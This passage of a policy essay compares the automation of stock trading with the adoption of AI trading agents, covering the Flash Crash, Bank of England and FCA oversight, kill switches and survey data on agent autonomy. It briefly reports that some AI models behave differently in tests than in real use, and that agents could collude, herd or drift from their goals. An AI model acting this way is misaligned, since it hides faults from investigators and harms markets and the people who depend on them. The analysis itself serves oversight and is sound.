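Some activities also can't stop safely. Hammond and colleagues expect groups of agents to help run power supplies and transport networks, where a 15-minute halt could itself be disastrous. Chan and colleagues write that an agent may be hard to shut down if other systems depend on it, or if its owner would fall behind competitors without it.

People may not intervene even when they have time to. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings in 2022 also had time to read them. The third premise is therefore too narrow, since people might still supervise slower machines poorly.

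### Repairing failures

Failures in markets are easier to repair than most. Exchanges can cancel a trade and return the shares and money, but nobody can undo a missile launch. Financial losses are also easy to notice. In 2012, Knight Capital was losing money so fast that it had a strong reason to find the fault that morning.

Chan and colleagues give a very different example, an agent that screens a company's job applications, conducts interviews, chooses whom to hire and later evaluates the people it hired. If the agent is biased, its own evaluations may not reveal this, and the worst effects may appear only when somebody compares many companies. Nothing like a collapsing share price would alert people to the problem, so they might take years to start fixing it, and by then companies could depend on the agents.

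Investigators of market failures also have detailed records, though they still needed months to explain the Flash Crash. Most uses of AI agents have no similar records. Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to provide them: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents did. They don't call for immediate adoption, because such records could threaten privacy and give more power to the companies that hold them.

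Records would help less if an AI agent behaved differently under investigation. Engineers can rerun a fixed program with the same inputs and watch it repeat a mistake. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. If such a model failed, a rerun might show good behavior and leave the cause unexplained.

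These differences are good reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same path as trading, but they don't justify less caution. Regulators and exchanges could tolerate the Flash Crash partly because they could cancel trades, count losses and study records. In a field where this isn't possible, a similar failure might do permanent harm. It might also frighten people into no longer delegating to machines, which never happened in markets.

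### Whether there was a way back

The last premise is weaker than it looks even for markets, because no authority has seriously tried to return trading to people. A rough calculation suggests that doing so would take about 9,400 people. NYSE-listed shares averaged 22.1 million trades a day in 2009, and a person handling one trade every ten seconds would complete 2,340 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The market would probably need fewer people, since investors would stop splitting their orders into such small pieces.

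A market with people in charge is therefore possible but would be slower and more expensive. The NYSE did bring people back to its floor after closing it in March 2020, but they still had colleagues, equipment and recent experience. A firm that had replaced its traders 20 years earlier would have to train new ones. The stock market is not a precedent for the much more extreme, irreversible change that Critch and Russell imagine, in which people depend on automated companies for basic needs and can no longer stop them.

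### AI agents in trading

Trading firms can now replace programs that follow fixed rules with AI agents that plan and adapt, which is beginning to test part of the analogy. This time, regulators know what happened after the earlier shift to algorithmic trading.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that if many agents responded in the same way to the same event, they could make prices swing more sharply in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from their original ones. She also doubted that firms could realistically keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. A senior regulator has therefore publicly accepted the third premise before agents do much of the trading.

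One of several possible safeguards Breeden raised is to build public policy aims into agents' goals. This would be a programmed version of the specialist's old duty to keep the market fair and orderly. A firm whose agent kept buying in a crash might lose money to competitors whose agents didn't, so regulators would probably have to make this compulsory.

Another is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A switch that turned off only the AI agents could remove buyers while prices were falling, as happened in individual shares on 6 May 2010 when market makers paused their programs. Stopping everyone's trading would avoid this only if linked markets stopped too, which they did not in the sterling crash of 2016.

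Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or make markets more volatile. Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He described the job as monitoring how AI use was growing and looking for risks the Bank had missed.

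By November 2026 Hall was warning that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning was about what agents could do, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 statement, which was about existing risk. Two of the three dangers were already in the 2024 speech. So far, researchers have produced the collusion only in simulations.

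Hall also said in 2024 that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. This directly addresses Critch and Russell's worry about diffusion of responsibility, and it should work when one firm's agent misbehaves. It works less well when many agents cause harm together. The committee accepted in its November 2026 assessment that agents could drain liquidity even if each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That was also the problem in 2010, when the crash did not depend on any program malfunctioning.

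### What firms let agents do

The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA and published in October. Business Quarter reports how many firms used agents at each level of independence:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
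| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some firms must use agents at several levels. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, confirms that few firms let AI trade on its own. Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents carry out trades within the next year, according to a *Financial Times* story summarized in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

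Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 percent means roughly two firms, and the answers were self-reported. The survey also counts firms instead of trades. In the 2013 European data, only about 5 percent of trading groups were HFT firms, but they accounted for 24 percent of the value traded, so a few large firms with autonomous agents could affect a market even if the survey showed very low adoption. The survey is British, so it can't show what firms in the US market are doing.

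Seers (2026) reported in June that another survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52 percent of finance firms were already using agents. The two surveys may have covered different firms and used different definitions, so the gap between 52 and 80 percent does not necessarily reflect rapid growth.

The meaning of "AI" matters even more. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Yet Goldman Sachs had a high-frequency trading desk by 2009, and Tyler Capital's machine-learning programs were trading futures in 2017. The four firms must mean something narrower by AI than a program that chooses trades. Firms that gradually add planning and language models to their existing programs may disagree about when a program becomes an agent, and could start using agents without changing their answers to the survey.

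The survey also supports Hammond and colleagues' concern about many agents sharing a few models. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

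Suppose 50 firms use separately built models, and each model has a 1 percent chance of misreading a particular announcement and selling. The chance that five or more firms sell by mistake is about 1 in 7,000. If all 50 use the same model and it makes the same mistake at every firm, all 50 have a 1 percent chance of selling together. The average number of mistaken sellers is the same in both cases, so a firm that tests only its own model wouldn't see the difference.

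St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders doubt agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in this forecast, as the NYSE's floor traders did when they warned about full automation. The floor traders were partly right about the value of people, but most of their jobs still disappeared.

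### Open decision or drift

British authorities are discussing this step much earlier than US regulators discussed HFT. The SEC asked the public about HFT only after it had apparently come to dominate trading. The Bank and the FCA are measuring the use of agents at a time when very few firms report broad autonomy.

Members of Parliament pushed UK financial authorities to move faster. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticized their "wait-and-see approach" and said it exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank of England rejected that description and said it was running simulations and working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, including whether they would herd, or all trade in the same direction (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing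 AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also said risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

One of these experiments, Project Logos, has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank runs it with the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. If the project shows which designs make agents herd, regulators could act before firms adopt those designs. The SEC had no comparable test of automated trading when it adopted Regulation NMS in 2005. But the agents in the simulation may not behave like those that firms eventually build, especially once firms compete to improve them.

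The FCA is working on rules of conduct. In October 2026 it was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA set out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

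The discussion is public, but firms are still making the choices individually. This resembles the years after 2005, when trading firms decided privately to let programs set prices after officials had publicly chosen automatic execution. Breeden acknowledged that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". If regulators keep those rules while firms give agents more authority, most of the change could happen without a vote.

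One way to prevent this would be to state in advance how much autonomy is acceptable and what evidence would justify more. The November assessment calls for safeguards to develop as agents gain authority but, according to Business Quarter, does not specify which safeguards must be ready at which level of authority. Suppose a later survey finds that 20 percent of firms use broadly autonomous agents, and regulators again call this limited because nothing has gone wrong. Without a limit set beforehand, it would be hard to tell whether regulators had learned that agents were safe or had only become used to them.
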